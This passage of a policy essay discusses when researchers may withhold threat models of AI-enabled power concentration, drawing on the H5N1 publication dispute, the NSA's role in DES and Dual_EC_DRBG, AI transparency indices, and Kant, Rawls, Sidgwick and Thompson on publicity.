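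This recommendation was not legally binding, but the journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, as CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in *Nature* in May 2012, quotes the board's acting chair, Paul Keim, as saying that everyone had panned the plan to redact. The head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly, which left only full publication or none. At a meeting in Geneva in February 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka had explained that their viruses weren't necessarily lethal to the ferrets, which some people had not realised.

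The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to release the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data could improve surveillance of dangerous strains, and that withholding the data could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could be used immediately and directly to cause harm, and that most of the benefits were unlikely to arrive soon.

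One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting's organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured release. He wrote in a leaked letter, described in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), that some of the technical experts did similar research and had a stake in the result, but that he was not suggesting a sinister motive. (Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News.) According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), an NIH official rejected the charge, saying that some of his claims rested on misunderstandings and that he hadn't commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

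NIH had paid for the flu research and also managed the board. Michael Imperiale, a board member who voted to publish both papers, told *Nature* that he had thought about the risk of voting against his funder but followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

Between the two votes, the board's members got new facts and revised papers, and they lost the option of redaction. Any of these could have changed a vote, so the record doesn't show whether the board was too cautious at first. The board did not habitually block papers. In 2005 it cleared two studies of the 1918 flu virus, a decision Keim later had some regrets about. According to a statement hosted by the University of Maryland (2016), the government had asked the board to review only six manuscripts in more than a decade, and there were two known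 cases in which journals rejected papers because editors and authors could not agree on redactions. These figures leave out any papers that authors quietly dropped.

The split vote is more informative for research on power concentration. Eighteen people read the same revised papers, questioned the same scientists and attended the same classified briefing, and they still split twelve to six over whether one paper was dangerous. Experts judging a threat model for a coup would have no experiments like the ferret studies to go on. They would probably disagree at least as much, so an author who consults only one of them could get either answer.

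Outsiders can argue about the H5N1 decision because the board published its votes and reasons, although NIH noted that the members had also considered unpublished epidemiological data and security information. No comparable public record exists for decisions to withhold research on power concentration.

### Over-classification

Government secrecy is another test of whether gatekeepers withhold too much. In 1997 a US commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government was keeping too many secrets, and that this made the important ones harder to protect. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 terrorist attacks, reported in 2004 that officials had an incentive to over-classify, because they risked punishment for sharing too much while nobody had to bear the long-term harm from excessive secrecy. In January 2022 Avril Haines, then Director of National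 Intelligence, wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system were undermining national security by slowing the sharing of information.

These are officials' judgments, and we can't infer from them what share of classified documents should have been public. Measuring that would require re-reviewing a large sample under a standard everyone accepted. But the complaint is more believable because the officials had seen far more secret material than outside critics had, and because Haines was criticising a system she helped run.

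Officials probably have a stronger incentive to over-classify than researchers have to withhold a paper, since an official who discloses secrets can go to prison. But the classification system has written categories, officials with named responsibilities and formal ways to request a review. A researcher whose senior colleague advises against publishing may have none of these.

### Managers who prefer not to know

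Fear of blame can also lead the person in charge to avoid finding out what researchers are doing. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky 2024, Cambridge University Press) analyses this with a mathematical model of a government agency, in which a researcher wants to run a controversial pilot study and her manager decides whether to develop the result.

The pilot carries a political cost k, and putting the finished product to use carries a cost c. Whoever takes a decision pays its full cost, while the other person pays only a fraction x for working at the same agency. Let q be the chance that the pilot's results are good enough to persuade the manager, and V the expected value of the product in that case. If the researcher asks permission, the manager refuses whenever

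q(V − c) < k

If she goes ahead in secret, she pays for the pilot but only a fraction of the later cost. She will therefore do it whenever

q(V − xc) > k

Because xc is smaller than c, the researcher will run some projects that the manager would refuse, even if the two have the same values and face the same costs.

Suppose q = 20%, V = 50, c = 20, x = 10% and k = 8. If the researcher asks openly, the manager expects a gain of 6 at a cost of 8, and refuses. If she works in secret, she expects a gain of 9.6 at a cost of 8, and goes ahead. If the manager doesn't ask what she is doing, he expects 5.2, which is the gain of 6 minus his small share of the pilot's cost. If he does ask, he can shut the project down and get nothing, or approve it and lose 2. He is therefore better off not asking, even if an inspection would be free and reveal everything.

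Joseph and Poznansky apply the model to MKULTRA, the CIA's search for methods of mind control. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, authorised it in 1953 and exempted its first $300,000 from normal financial controls. Researchers gave LSD to people without their knowledge. After one of these people, Frank Olson, died, Dulles sent the lead researcher, Sidney Gottlieb, a letter criticising his judgment, but the investigators did not extend their audit to the whole programme. Gottlieb never explained why he had kept the worst details from his managers, and he destroyed the files on the verbal order of a later director, so the paper's account of his motives is partly inference.

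The same paper credits secrecy with some good results. Air Force managers would not adequately fund an early reconnaissance satellite because the technology was unproven and the spending might look wasteful. Its supporters moved the project to the CIA, where it became CORONA, the first American satellite of its kind. An agency that allows secret pilot projects will try more bad ideas, but also a few excellent ones that an open agency would have rejected.

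The model concerns research inside security agencies, so it can't show how often directors of research institutes avoid asking about their researchers' work, but it does suggest why one might. A director who reads a private memo on how insiders could take over an AI company becomes responsible for it, while a director who never asks can still take credit if it proves useful. The benefits of secrecy apply less well to a private threat model, because it doesn't come with a test of whether the idea works. In the security-agency model, the researcher gets that evidence from a pilot study and abandons the idea if the results are bad.

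### A small group with the same knowledge

When research on power concentration is restricted, a few people decide what the public may know about how a few people could take power, and the two groups may overlap. Virology mostly avoids this problem. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state and the leaders of AI projects, who are possible gatekeepers, among the likely culprits. If an employee of an AI company writes about how its chief executive could misuse its systems, the company may get to review the paper first. If a government classifies a study of how a president could bypass the courts, people who work for that president will decide who can read it.

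Restricted circulation also concentrates knowledge among fewer people. Someone planning to seize power would want a private collection of well-researched ways to do it, and the people who hold one would know more about the weak points than the public, the courts or most legislators. They might all be trustworthy today, but staff change jobs and organisations change leaders. Withholding research therefore has a security risk of its own, which a gatekeeper can easily overlook. Publishing everything may still be more dangerous, because it would give the same material to every would-be plotter.

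Gatekeepers are only partly comparable to the rulers they worry about. A few dozen researchers have no police to enforce a secrecy norm, and an author who disagrees can post the paper on a personal website. The gatekeepers' control over drafts still fits poorly with the field's aims, and outsiders may reasonably ask about their motives.

### When each author decides alone

Removing the gatekeepers would introduce a different bias. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call it the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each release something on their own, the least cautious of them decides for everyone. Suppose five researchers independently discover the same dangerous finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is

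1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Even if all five researchers were careful and well-meaning, the finding would still be published about two times in five. These figures are illustrative, but the risk grows with the number of people who can decide alone to publish. Publication is also hard to reverse, while a researcher who withholds a paper can still publish it later.

By the same arithmetic, the more people who must approve a harmless paper, the more likely it is to be blocked. Suppose it needs approval from a colleague, a funder, an employer, a journal editor and a government official, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. If any one objection is enough to stop it, the paper has a 41% chance of never being published. Authors can sometimes get round an objection by choosing another journal or forum, so real gatekeepers stop fewer papers than this example suggests.

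The bias towards release is serious only if several people are likely to have the same idea. With a single discoverer, the chance of a wrongful release in the example stays at 10%. If the five people judged independently and followed a majority vote, they would make each kind of mistake less than 1% of the time. Close colleagues often don't judge independently, so a vote among five of them would offer much less protection.

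## Why secrecy invites suspicion

Suppose a researcher finishes a paper on how the head of an AI company could misuse its systems to gain power, then decides not to publish it. She may fear that the paper would give someone ideas. She may also hope to work for the company, or have a friend there whom the paper would embarrass. In each case, outsiders see only that no paper appears and that its author, if she explains herself at all, calls it too dangerous. They can't check that explanation without reading the paper.

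### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders can still use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much the secrecy should change their opinion of her. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for research on power concentration.

Suppose outsiders start with a 20% probability that the researcher is self-serving, meaning that she would withhold work to protect herself or an ally. Self-serving researchers withhold papers like this one 90% of the time, and well-meaning researchers 30% of the time. Once outsiders learn that she has withheld the paper, the probability that she is self-serving becomes

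(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 43%

The probability that the researcher has bad intentions has more than doubled, though she is still more likely to be well-meaning. If she had published, that probability would have fallen to about 3%.

The answer depends heavily on how often well-meaning researchers would withhold the same paper. If she could have published without any risk, perhaps only 5% of them would have withheld it, and the probability that she is self-serving rises to 82%. If a strict secrecy norm led them to withhold 90% of such papers, the probability would stay at 20%, because well-meaning and self-serving researchers would withhold equally often. Such a norm protects both groups equally from suspicion.

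Now suppose that an independent reviewer reads the paper and approves the decision to withhold it. The reviewer would approve 95% of well-meaning decisions and 20% of self-serving ones. Starting from 43%, the probability falls to

(0.43 × 0.20) ÷ (0.43 × 0.20 + 0.57 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

This is lower than before anyone knew about the secrecy. An objection from the same reviewer would have raised it to 92%.

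A reviewer's approval reassures outsiders only if the reviewer is much less willing to approve self-serving decisions than well-meaning ones. A close friend of the researcher might approve 95% of her decisions whatever her motive, and outsiders would learn nothing from that approval. More realistically, suppose researchers pick their own reviewers. Well-meaning researchers get approval 95% of the time, whether or not the reviewer is a friend, but self-serving ones choose a friend four times out of five. Self-serving decisions are then approved 80% of the time.

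| Reviewer | Approves well-meaning decisions | Approves self-serving decisions | Probability of self-serving motive after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 20% | 14% |
| Chosen by the researcher | 95% | 80% | 39% |
| Close friend | 95% | 95% | 43% |

Even a good review won't satisfy everyone. Someone who starts at 50%, perhaps after bad experiences with AI companies, rises to 75% on learning of the secrecy and is still at 39% after the independent approval. Both observers reason correctly from the same evidence.

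Outsiders also react only to secrecy they notice, so a researcher can avoid suspicion by quietly dropping a topic instead of marking a redaction or announcing that she has shelved a paper. This gives even well-meaning researchers a reason not to disclose that they have withheld something.

### Taylor's argument from "infohazard"

In a December 2021 essay, Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued that when people treat "infohazard" (short for information hazard) as an important concept, this is itself evidence that their interests conflict. The essay is listed in *Information hazards*, LessWrong's index of forum posts on the subject.

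Her argument starts from a theorem in decision theory: an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by learning something. Let w be the true state of the world, a an action, u(w, a) how good the outcome is for the reasoner, and o the thing she might learn. Then

max over a of Σ P(w) u(w, a) ≤ Σ P(o) × [max over a of Σ P(w | o) u(w, a)]

The left side sums over the possible states and gives the best result she can expect if she acts now. The right side is what she can expect if she first learns o and then picks the best action given o. The right side can't be smaller, because she can ignore o and do what she would have done anyway.

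For example, a legislator must choose between two safeguards. She thinks there is a 60% chance that only the first works and a 40% chance that only the second does, and a working safeguard is worth 10. If she chooses now, she picks the first and expects a value of 6. If she will first learn from a reliable report which one works, she expects 10. If the report is irrelevant, she still expects 6. A true but misleading report could lead her to the wrong choice, but she can't expect that before reading it.

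Taylor inferred that people who keep information from someone usually do so because their goals differ from that person's. Of the 33 types of information hazard in Bostrom's paper, she judged that 12 clearly involved adversaries. Another nine involved, or might have involved, some conflict. The remaining 12 mostly depended on flaws in human reasoning, such as enjoying a film less after hearing the ending. She acknowledged that this count was weak evidence because Bostrom's examples might be unrepresentative.

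Taylor also looked for a case in which ideal reasoners with a shared goal are worse off for knowing more. Two friends want to meet for coffee but can't contact each other, and they know of only one café. Both then learn of another café from a billboard. Now they may go to different places and miss each other. This can happen only if the two cafés are about equally good, since otherwise both would choose the better one. She concluded that such cases exist but are unusual.

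She was most suspicious of people who say they are withholding information for the listener's own good. Cult leaders often tell followers that they aren't ready for certain teachings. The followers may need those teachings to judge whether the leaders deserve their trust, so they can't tell protection from manipulation.

Research on power concentration fits the theorem well. A would-be dictator can expect to gain from reading a good threat model, at everyone else's expense. The conflict of interest is real, as Taylor's argument predicts, but the person withholding the paper isn't necessarily at fault. She may be on the same side as nearly all of its potential readers. Legislators and voters lose useful information because publishing it would also give it to the would-be dictator.

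The inference also adds little here, because researchers in this field already say openly that they worry about people who want power. It would add more if a researcher claimed to be withholding a paper because ordinary readers would be happier not knowing what it says.

Taylor's practical advice is more useful than her general inference. She recommended working out who loses when information stays hidden and who might misuse it if it spread. In the example of the company head, secrecy deprives employees, legislators and the board of a warning. If he is the only person who could use the method and he already knows about it, withholding the paper protects only him. If rivals could copy it, the case for secrecy is much stronger.

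In July 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Taylor had worked, objected that "infohazard" should be reserved for information that people would rather not hear themselves, such as a spoiler for a novel they are reading. He contrasted this with a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. An average person might even benefit from knowing the method, because they could sell it, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. He came to prefer "exfohazard" for this kind of information. A commenter replied that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in the broad sense, which includes such information, and that the narrow sense is uncommon.

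Bostrom's definition of an infohazard, which Convergence Analysis quotes, covers both information that causes harm directly and information that enables someone to cause it. Yudkowsky uses the word for information that hurts the person who learns it, so a threat model for a coup would usually not qualify. His objection matters for trust because the broader usage can blur the claim that someone else might misuse the information with the claim that the listener is better off not knowing it. People who make the first claim acknowledge a conflict with a third party, but accepting the second requires the kind of trust that worried Taylor.

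### The DES cipher

In two cases from cryptography, outsiders suspected the secretive National Security Agency (NSA) and later learned much more about what it had done. The NSA breaks foreign codes and also helps protect American communications.

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed, for its unclassified data. The government published the whole algorithm, including eight tables known as S-boxes, but not the reasons for choosing those tables. The NSA had advised IBM, and many people suspected that the tables contained a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the agency read encrypted messages.

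Participants at a government workshop in September 1977 complained that they could not fully assess the cipher without the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information that emerged during testing. Senate staff then carried out a classified study based on interviews and more than 200 pages of documents. Its short public summary, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. Outsiders couldn't check the interviews or documents, so they had to decide how far to trust the committee.

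The reasons came out when one of the IBM designers published them. According to Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, IBM had known since 1974 about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. At each stage the cipher combines message bits with key bits using XOR, an operation (written ⊕) that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. For message bits a and b and key bits k,

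(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference going into a table without knowing the key. If the table often turns that difference into the same output difference, the attacker can guess how the difference changes over the cipher's sixteen rounds, and a correct guess reveals some information about the key.

IBM chose the tables to make such guesses unreliable. For any given input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs could produce the same output difference, so a guess at one table would be right at most a quarter of the time. If the tables are treated as independent, a guess that had to be right at n of them would succeed with probability at most (1/4)^n. Other design rules ensured that any such guess would have to be right at many tables. As a result, the attack needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

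The suspect tables had made DES stronger against an attack that worked on many other ciphers. IBM and the NSA had kept quiet because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack, which outside researchers did not publish until 1990.

Critics had better grounds for suspicion about the key. IBM had wanted 64 bits, but DES used 56, which left 1/256 as many keys to try. According to the Senate summary, the NSA had "convinced IBM" that a shorter key was sufficient. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) reports that the NSA's own internal history later confirmed that the agency's pressure had forced the change. In 1998 a machine that cost $250,000 cracked a DES message in 56 hours. At the same rate, a comparable search for a 64-bit key would have taken about twenty months.

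The Senate's reviewers were apparently right about the tables, but their summary made the decision about the key sound more voluntary than the internal history did. Outsiders may have good reason to accept a single approval for some of the decisions it covers and not others.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

In the early 2000s the NSA promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that turns a short random input into a long string of bits that should look random. Computers use such bits to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the bits can read the encrypted messages. The generator used two fixed parameters, P and Q. An outsider could not feasibly work out how they were mathematically related, but whoever chose them could have known the relationship and used it as a backdoor.

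Several features of the generator looked odd. It was far slower than its competitors, and its output was slightly biased. The NSA had first taken it to two standards bodies with few academic members, then to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards companies use worldwide. When NIST asked about a possible backdoor, the NSA replied that users could choose their own parameters. NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm, but didn't ask whether that was possible. It found no such evidence and approved the generator.

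In 2007 the researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly described the possible backdoor. Certicom, a Canadian company, had filed a patent application on it in 2005 but had not publicised the application. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen note in *Dual EC* that the generator had long seemed suspicious before 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA effort to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influence standards. NIST advised against using the generator in the month those documents became public, and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014.

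The leaks made the suspicion much more credible but did not quite prove it. According to *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, a post on a cryptography blog, investigators in such cases never really get absolute proof, because some innocent explanation could usually fit the evidence. Kostyuk and Landau likewise write that there is strong reason to believe the NSA knew the relationship between P and Q.

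Secrecy is stronger evidence of a bad motive when an honest organization could easily have avoided it. This difference between DES and Dual_EC_DRBG was visible even before the leaks. Explaining the DES tables would have revealed a valuable attack, so even an honest agency had a reason to stay silent. With Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA could have picked P and Q by a public random procedure, which would have revealed nothing useful to an enemy.

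Secrecy also directed some of the suspicion at the wrong people. In the early 1990s, NIST staff privately argued for a digital signature method that industry preferred, but the NSA's representatives prevailed in a joint committee. The public didn't know about this disagreement, so when NIST announced the NSA's choice, cryptographers concluded that NIST was ignoring them. NIST's staff could have earned some trust if outsiders had been able to see their side of the argument.

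NIST recovered fairly well from the 2013 revelations. Some governments and companies became more interested in writing their own standards, but Kostyuk and Landau found that almost a decade later, no credible alternative had emerged. NIST had earned trust by choosing the successor to DES in an open international competition, where researchers published their attacks on one another's designs. A young research field has less of a record to rely on.

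In both cases the algorithm was public, so outsiders could test it even though its designers kept their reasons secret. Outsiders can't test a wholly private threat model, so suspicion about it could last longer than suspicion about the DES tables did, whether or not the suspicion is justified.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies often have both commercial and safety reasons for withholding the same information. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for omitting details. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. A company that cared only about competitors would still have an incentive to mention safety, because it sounds better. But OpenAI did admit to the commercial motive, which a company trying to disguise a trade secret as a precaution would probably have left out.

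Developers seem to have become less open since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a study that scores companies on 100 indicators, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the 2025 average as 41, still slightly above the 37 of 2023.

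The fall is partly due to changes in the index. Its researchers made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored four companies for the first time. Those four averaged about 22 points and the other nine roughly 50, so the newcomers account for a large part of the apparent decline. Some companies' scores still fell steeply, with Meta losing 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% a year earlier.

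OpenAI, Google, Amazon and three other companies scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Safety might explain some of that secrecy, but it is a less convincing reason for saying little about the copyright and licensing of training data, which would be more useful in a copyright case than in an attempt to seize power. Midjourney, which makes image generators, tied for the lowest overall score with 14 points, while IBM scored 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

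The index measures what companies disclose, which shows how much outsiders have to take on trust but not why companies withhold the rest. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), companies also rarely release their training code, which makes their results harder to reproduce or check. People who have often heard "safety" given alongside "competition" as a reason for secrecy may be less willing to accept it from a researcher, even one with nothing to sell.

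### Conflicts of interest

A researcher has a conflict of interest when she has a stake that could bias her judgment, whether or not it does. Acting in bad faith means deliberately giving a false reason. Someone can have a serious conflict and still judge honestly, or have no financial stake and lie to help a friend.

In research on power concentration, the most relevant ties are to the AI companies whose leaders might seize power. A researcher might own shares in one, have worked there, receive grants from one of its investors, or need its staff to answer her questions. Any of these ties could make her reluctant to publish something damaging about the company. A researcher known for criticizing AI companies may instead gain from exaggerating the danger.

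The public record of the field's funding is incomplete because some of the money is private. Private funding can be entirely proper, but outsiders can't take a financial tie into account if neither the donor nor the recipient discloses it.

Readers can already see some researchers' interests from published work. Rose Hadshar, for example, wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to a field in which she also works, so she has a professional stake in the field's importance. That isn't evidence that she doubts her own advice, and readers can take her stake into account because both roles are public.

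The coups report names company leaders among the likely culprits, which is also slight evidence that its authors aren't shielding AI companies. But a general warning harms a company much less than a detailed account of its own weaknesses would.

A researcher's tie to an AI company should raise suspicion without settling the question. Suppose, as another illustration, that learning of the tie raises the probability that she is self-serving from 20% to 40%. Her decision to withhold a paper then raises it to 67%, and an independent reviewer's approval lowers it to 30%. That is about twice the probability for a researcher in the same position without the tie, but she is still probably acting in good faith.

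Outsiders may learn more from what a researcher withholds than from her tie to a former employer. If she publishes detailed papers about presidents and generals but calls every paper about her former employer too dangerous to publish, the pattern is hard to explain by danger alone. Outsiders can rarely see such a pattern, because they would need a list of the withheld papers and their subjects.

Excluding everyone with ties to an interested organization would remove much of the expertise. When the US government asked for proposals for the cipher that became DES, the agency in charge had no cryptographers, so it relied on the NSA to evaluate the proposals. The NSA knew the most about ciphers but also had an interest in being able to break them. People who have worked inside AI companies may know best how an insider could misuse those companies' systems.

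Coppersmith had an obvious interest in defending DES, and his paper opens by disclosing that he had helped design it and held strong opinions about its history. Readers didn't need to trust him completely, because they could check whether DES's public tables followed the rules he described. A researcher who withholds a threat model can disclose her interests just as fully, but her readers can't check her analysis.

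## Whether policy can rest on undisclosed reasons

When a researcher doesn't publish a threat model, outsiders lose whatever they could have learned from it. If she also uses it to persuade a legislature, they may have to obey a law without being able to find out why it exists, and even people who think she is honest could object to that.

Trust is a belief about how well someone will judge or behave, while legitimacy is a right to decide. A voter can trust an institute's analysis of coups but deny its right to make law, and can accept a legislature's laws as binding while distrusting the legislature. Good motives therefore don't give a secretive group the right to make policy.

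Philosophers describe legitimate authority as content-independent. A driver should obey a speed limit she thinks slightly too low, because the body that set it had the right to do so. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, an essay in political philosophy, uses this idea to ask whether democratic states can legitimately use power in secret. Whatever the answer, a research institute has no such authority. It can contribute only reasons to a law, and if it withholds them, it is asking legislators to act solely on the judgment of unelected people.

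### When researchers owe an explanation

Private researchers have no general duty to publish. They can drop a paper because it bores them, and they don't normally have to explain publicly why they dropped a dangerous one. Asking for binding rules is different because companies would have to pay for compliance, officials would have to enforce the rules, and people who disagreed could not opt out.

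The other strong case for disclosure is the steering of large funds. A donor who supports one project among hundreds owes the public little, but a foundation owes more when it supplies most of a small field's money, because it decides which questions anyone can afford to study. Nadia Montazeri's *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023), a forum post also titled *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, claims that the foundation Open Philanthropy acted as gatekeeper for all efforts to build a biosecurity community within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Montazeri disclosed that the foundation funded her research.

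The head of biosecurity grants at another funder, Effective Giving, replied that their organisation could be much more open without revealing dangerous information, and that the obstacles were staff time, relationships with possible donors and public relations. These are understandable reasons for saying little, but a funder who mentioned only information hazards would give applicants the wrong explanation.

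### The publicity condition

The publicity condition requires that the makers of a rule or policy be able to state it openly and defend it to the people it affects. Its best-known source is Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that, for Kant, an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its own territory. If the large state announced its principle, small states would unite against it, and Kant took this need for concealment as a sign of injustice.

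Kant's test can show that a principle is wrong, but not that it is right. Kant thought that a ruler with irresistible power could announce that he would execute rebels, since the announcement would not weaken him. By this reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more of his principles pass. A group that had entrenched itself with AI could announce almost anything, so its openness would offer little reassurance.

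The test applies to principles, so facts can stay secret. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody there, though the raid may be just. They could still announce the broader principle that police may keep the dates of raids secret. Kant didn't say how broadly to state a principle. Ordinary police work fails the test if principles must be very narrow, but almost anything passes if they can be very broad.

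As a partial solution, the philosopher David Luban suggests that if publicity would defeat a policy, this counts against the policy only when people would have morally good grounds for resisting it. If publishing a threat model would defeat a safeguard by showing plotters how to avoid it, their resistance has no moral weight. But if the safeguard would fail because citizens would object to its real purpose, its advocates have a reason to reconsider.

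In his doctrine of public reason, the political philosopher John Rawls argued that lawmakers should justify political power by reasons that all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. He also wanted principles of justice that would still work if everyone knew them and knew that everyone else did. Citizens can't endorse a law's justification if it depends on a threat model they can't see, although the same law might rest on other reasons that they can examine.

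### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view. Utilitarians judge an act by how much good it produces, and publicity can change how much good that is. Sidgwick concluded that an act may be right if it stays secret and wrong if it becomes known. He added that people should keep this doctrine fairly secret too, because the public might misapply it. Philosophers call such a morality esoteric. In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) defines an esoteric theory as one that, if true, gives some people sufficient reason not to believe and rely on it.

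Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). In one of their examples, a general quietly lets a deserter with two young children escape a life sentence. If soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, so the general's mercy is right only while it stays secret.

Another example is closer to policy advocacy. Suppose well-off people ought to give away everything they can spare, but publicly asking for that much would put them off and raise less for the poor than asking for 10% of their income. On Sidgwick's view, a campaigner may publicly promote 10%, give more herself, and privately tell a few receptive friends that they should also give more.

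Rawls and some other philosophers hold that moral principles must by their nature be public. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that this view settles the question by definition. Someone can still sensibly ask whether a secret act that does the most good is justified, and answering that question requires a moral argument.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer take part of this criticism seriously. They imagine administrators who discuss, without consulting the local people, how best to rule them, and who come to believe that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone. Openness lets outsiders criticise such plans and respects most people's wish for honesty from those in authority. Partly for these reasons, De Lazari-Radek and Singer think consequentialists, who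 judge acts by their results, should usually avoid esoteric morality.

Brad Hooker, the main opponent of de Lazari-Radek and Singer, thinks people should follow the moral code whose general acceptance would have the best results, and he restates the publicity requirement in *Publicity in morality* (2010). But he lets people break ordinary rules to prevent disasters. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that preventing a disaster may sometimes require deception, in which case Hooker has to permit it too.

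An AI-enabled coup would be a disaster on almost any definition, so advocates could appeal to either theory. They would still need to be right that a coup is a serious danger, that the proposed law would help prevent it, and that disclosure would make things worse. Sidgwick's argument also depends on the reasons staying secret, which would be hard to ensure in a public campaign whose opponents will keep asking about its motives.

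### Thompson's answer

Democracies need publicity to hold officials to account, but some of their policies would fail if made public. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that officials may keep particular facts secret if citizens can openly debate the decision to keep such facts secret, and if someone is accountable for that decision. For example, citizens could debate whether police should keep the dates of raids secret without being told the dates.

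Citizens can do this only if they know that there are secrets. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), David Pozen uses the example of a government agency with photographs of detainee abuse. The photographs are a shallow secret if the public knows that the agency is withholding photographs, and a deep one if nobody outside a small group of similar officials suspects that they exist. Thompson and Amy Gutmann had earlier pointed out that citizens can challenge the keepers of a shallow secret but are at the mercy of those who keep a deep one. Pozen treats the difference as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know about the secret, who they are, how much they know and when they find out.

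Sometimes an agency can't admit that a document exists without revealing its contents. American law allows the agency to refuse to confirm or deny that the document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such refusals can pass Kant's test if the public has debated the permissible grounds for them and there are procedural checks. This arrangement could also satisfy Thompson, although the public would know less about what was being withheld.

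### Three ways to approach a legislature

Suppose advocates want a law requiring independent experts to test military AI systems for hidden loyalties before the armed forces may use them. The advocates say a private threat model shows why existing checks would fail.

Sidgwick would permit the law's advocates to keep their analysis entirely private if the law did enough good and disclosing the analysis to anyone would do more harm than good. He might even permit them to hide that the analysis existed.

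The result of Kant's publicity test depends on how the principle is worded. Advocates could hardly announce that legislators should pass laws on evidence nobody may see, because lobbyists for every other cause would claim the same privilege and sensible legislators would stop listening to all of them. But advocates could announce that they withhold details useful to someone planning a coup.

Rawls would not count the hidden analysis as a justification, so the law's supporters would have to justify it with other reasons. Thompson's account also rules out relying on the analysis. Legislators could openly debate whether to take the advocates' word, but no accountable person would have seen the evidence, so nobody could later answer for having kept it secret.

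**They show it only to a committee.** Thompson could accept this if the legislature first debated in public what kinds of evidence the committee may hear in private, and if the committee later had to answer for its decisions. It would also pass Kant's test, since a legislature can announce such an arrangement without defeating its purpose. Sidgwick would weigh the risk of a leak against the chance that a committee member notices a mistake. Rawls's doctrine is harder to satisfy, because other citizens still can't assess the secret reasons. The public arguments would need to justify the law on their own, but the committee could use the private evidence for decisions such as which systems the experts should test first.

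Closed sessions may also improve the discussion. James Madison thought that delegates to the US Constitutional Convention changed their minds more freely because they had not committed themselves in public. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that central bank advisers concerned about their careers were less likely to voice dissent when their meetings were public. The political theorist Jon Elster recommends private committee work followed by public debate in the full assembly, so that any deal has to survive scrutiny.

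Public debate has benefits that a committee can't fully replace. According to the Independent Institute's review of Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government*, openness lets citizens check whether anyone is representing them and may make it harder for special interests to capture a legislature. Capture is a particular worry here because the threat model might describe a coup by the president, and some committee members might be the president's allies.

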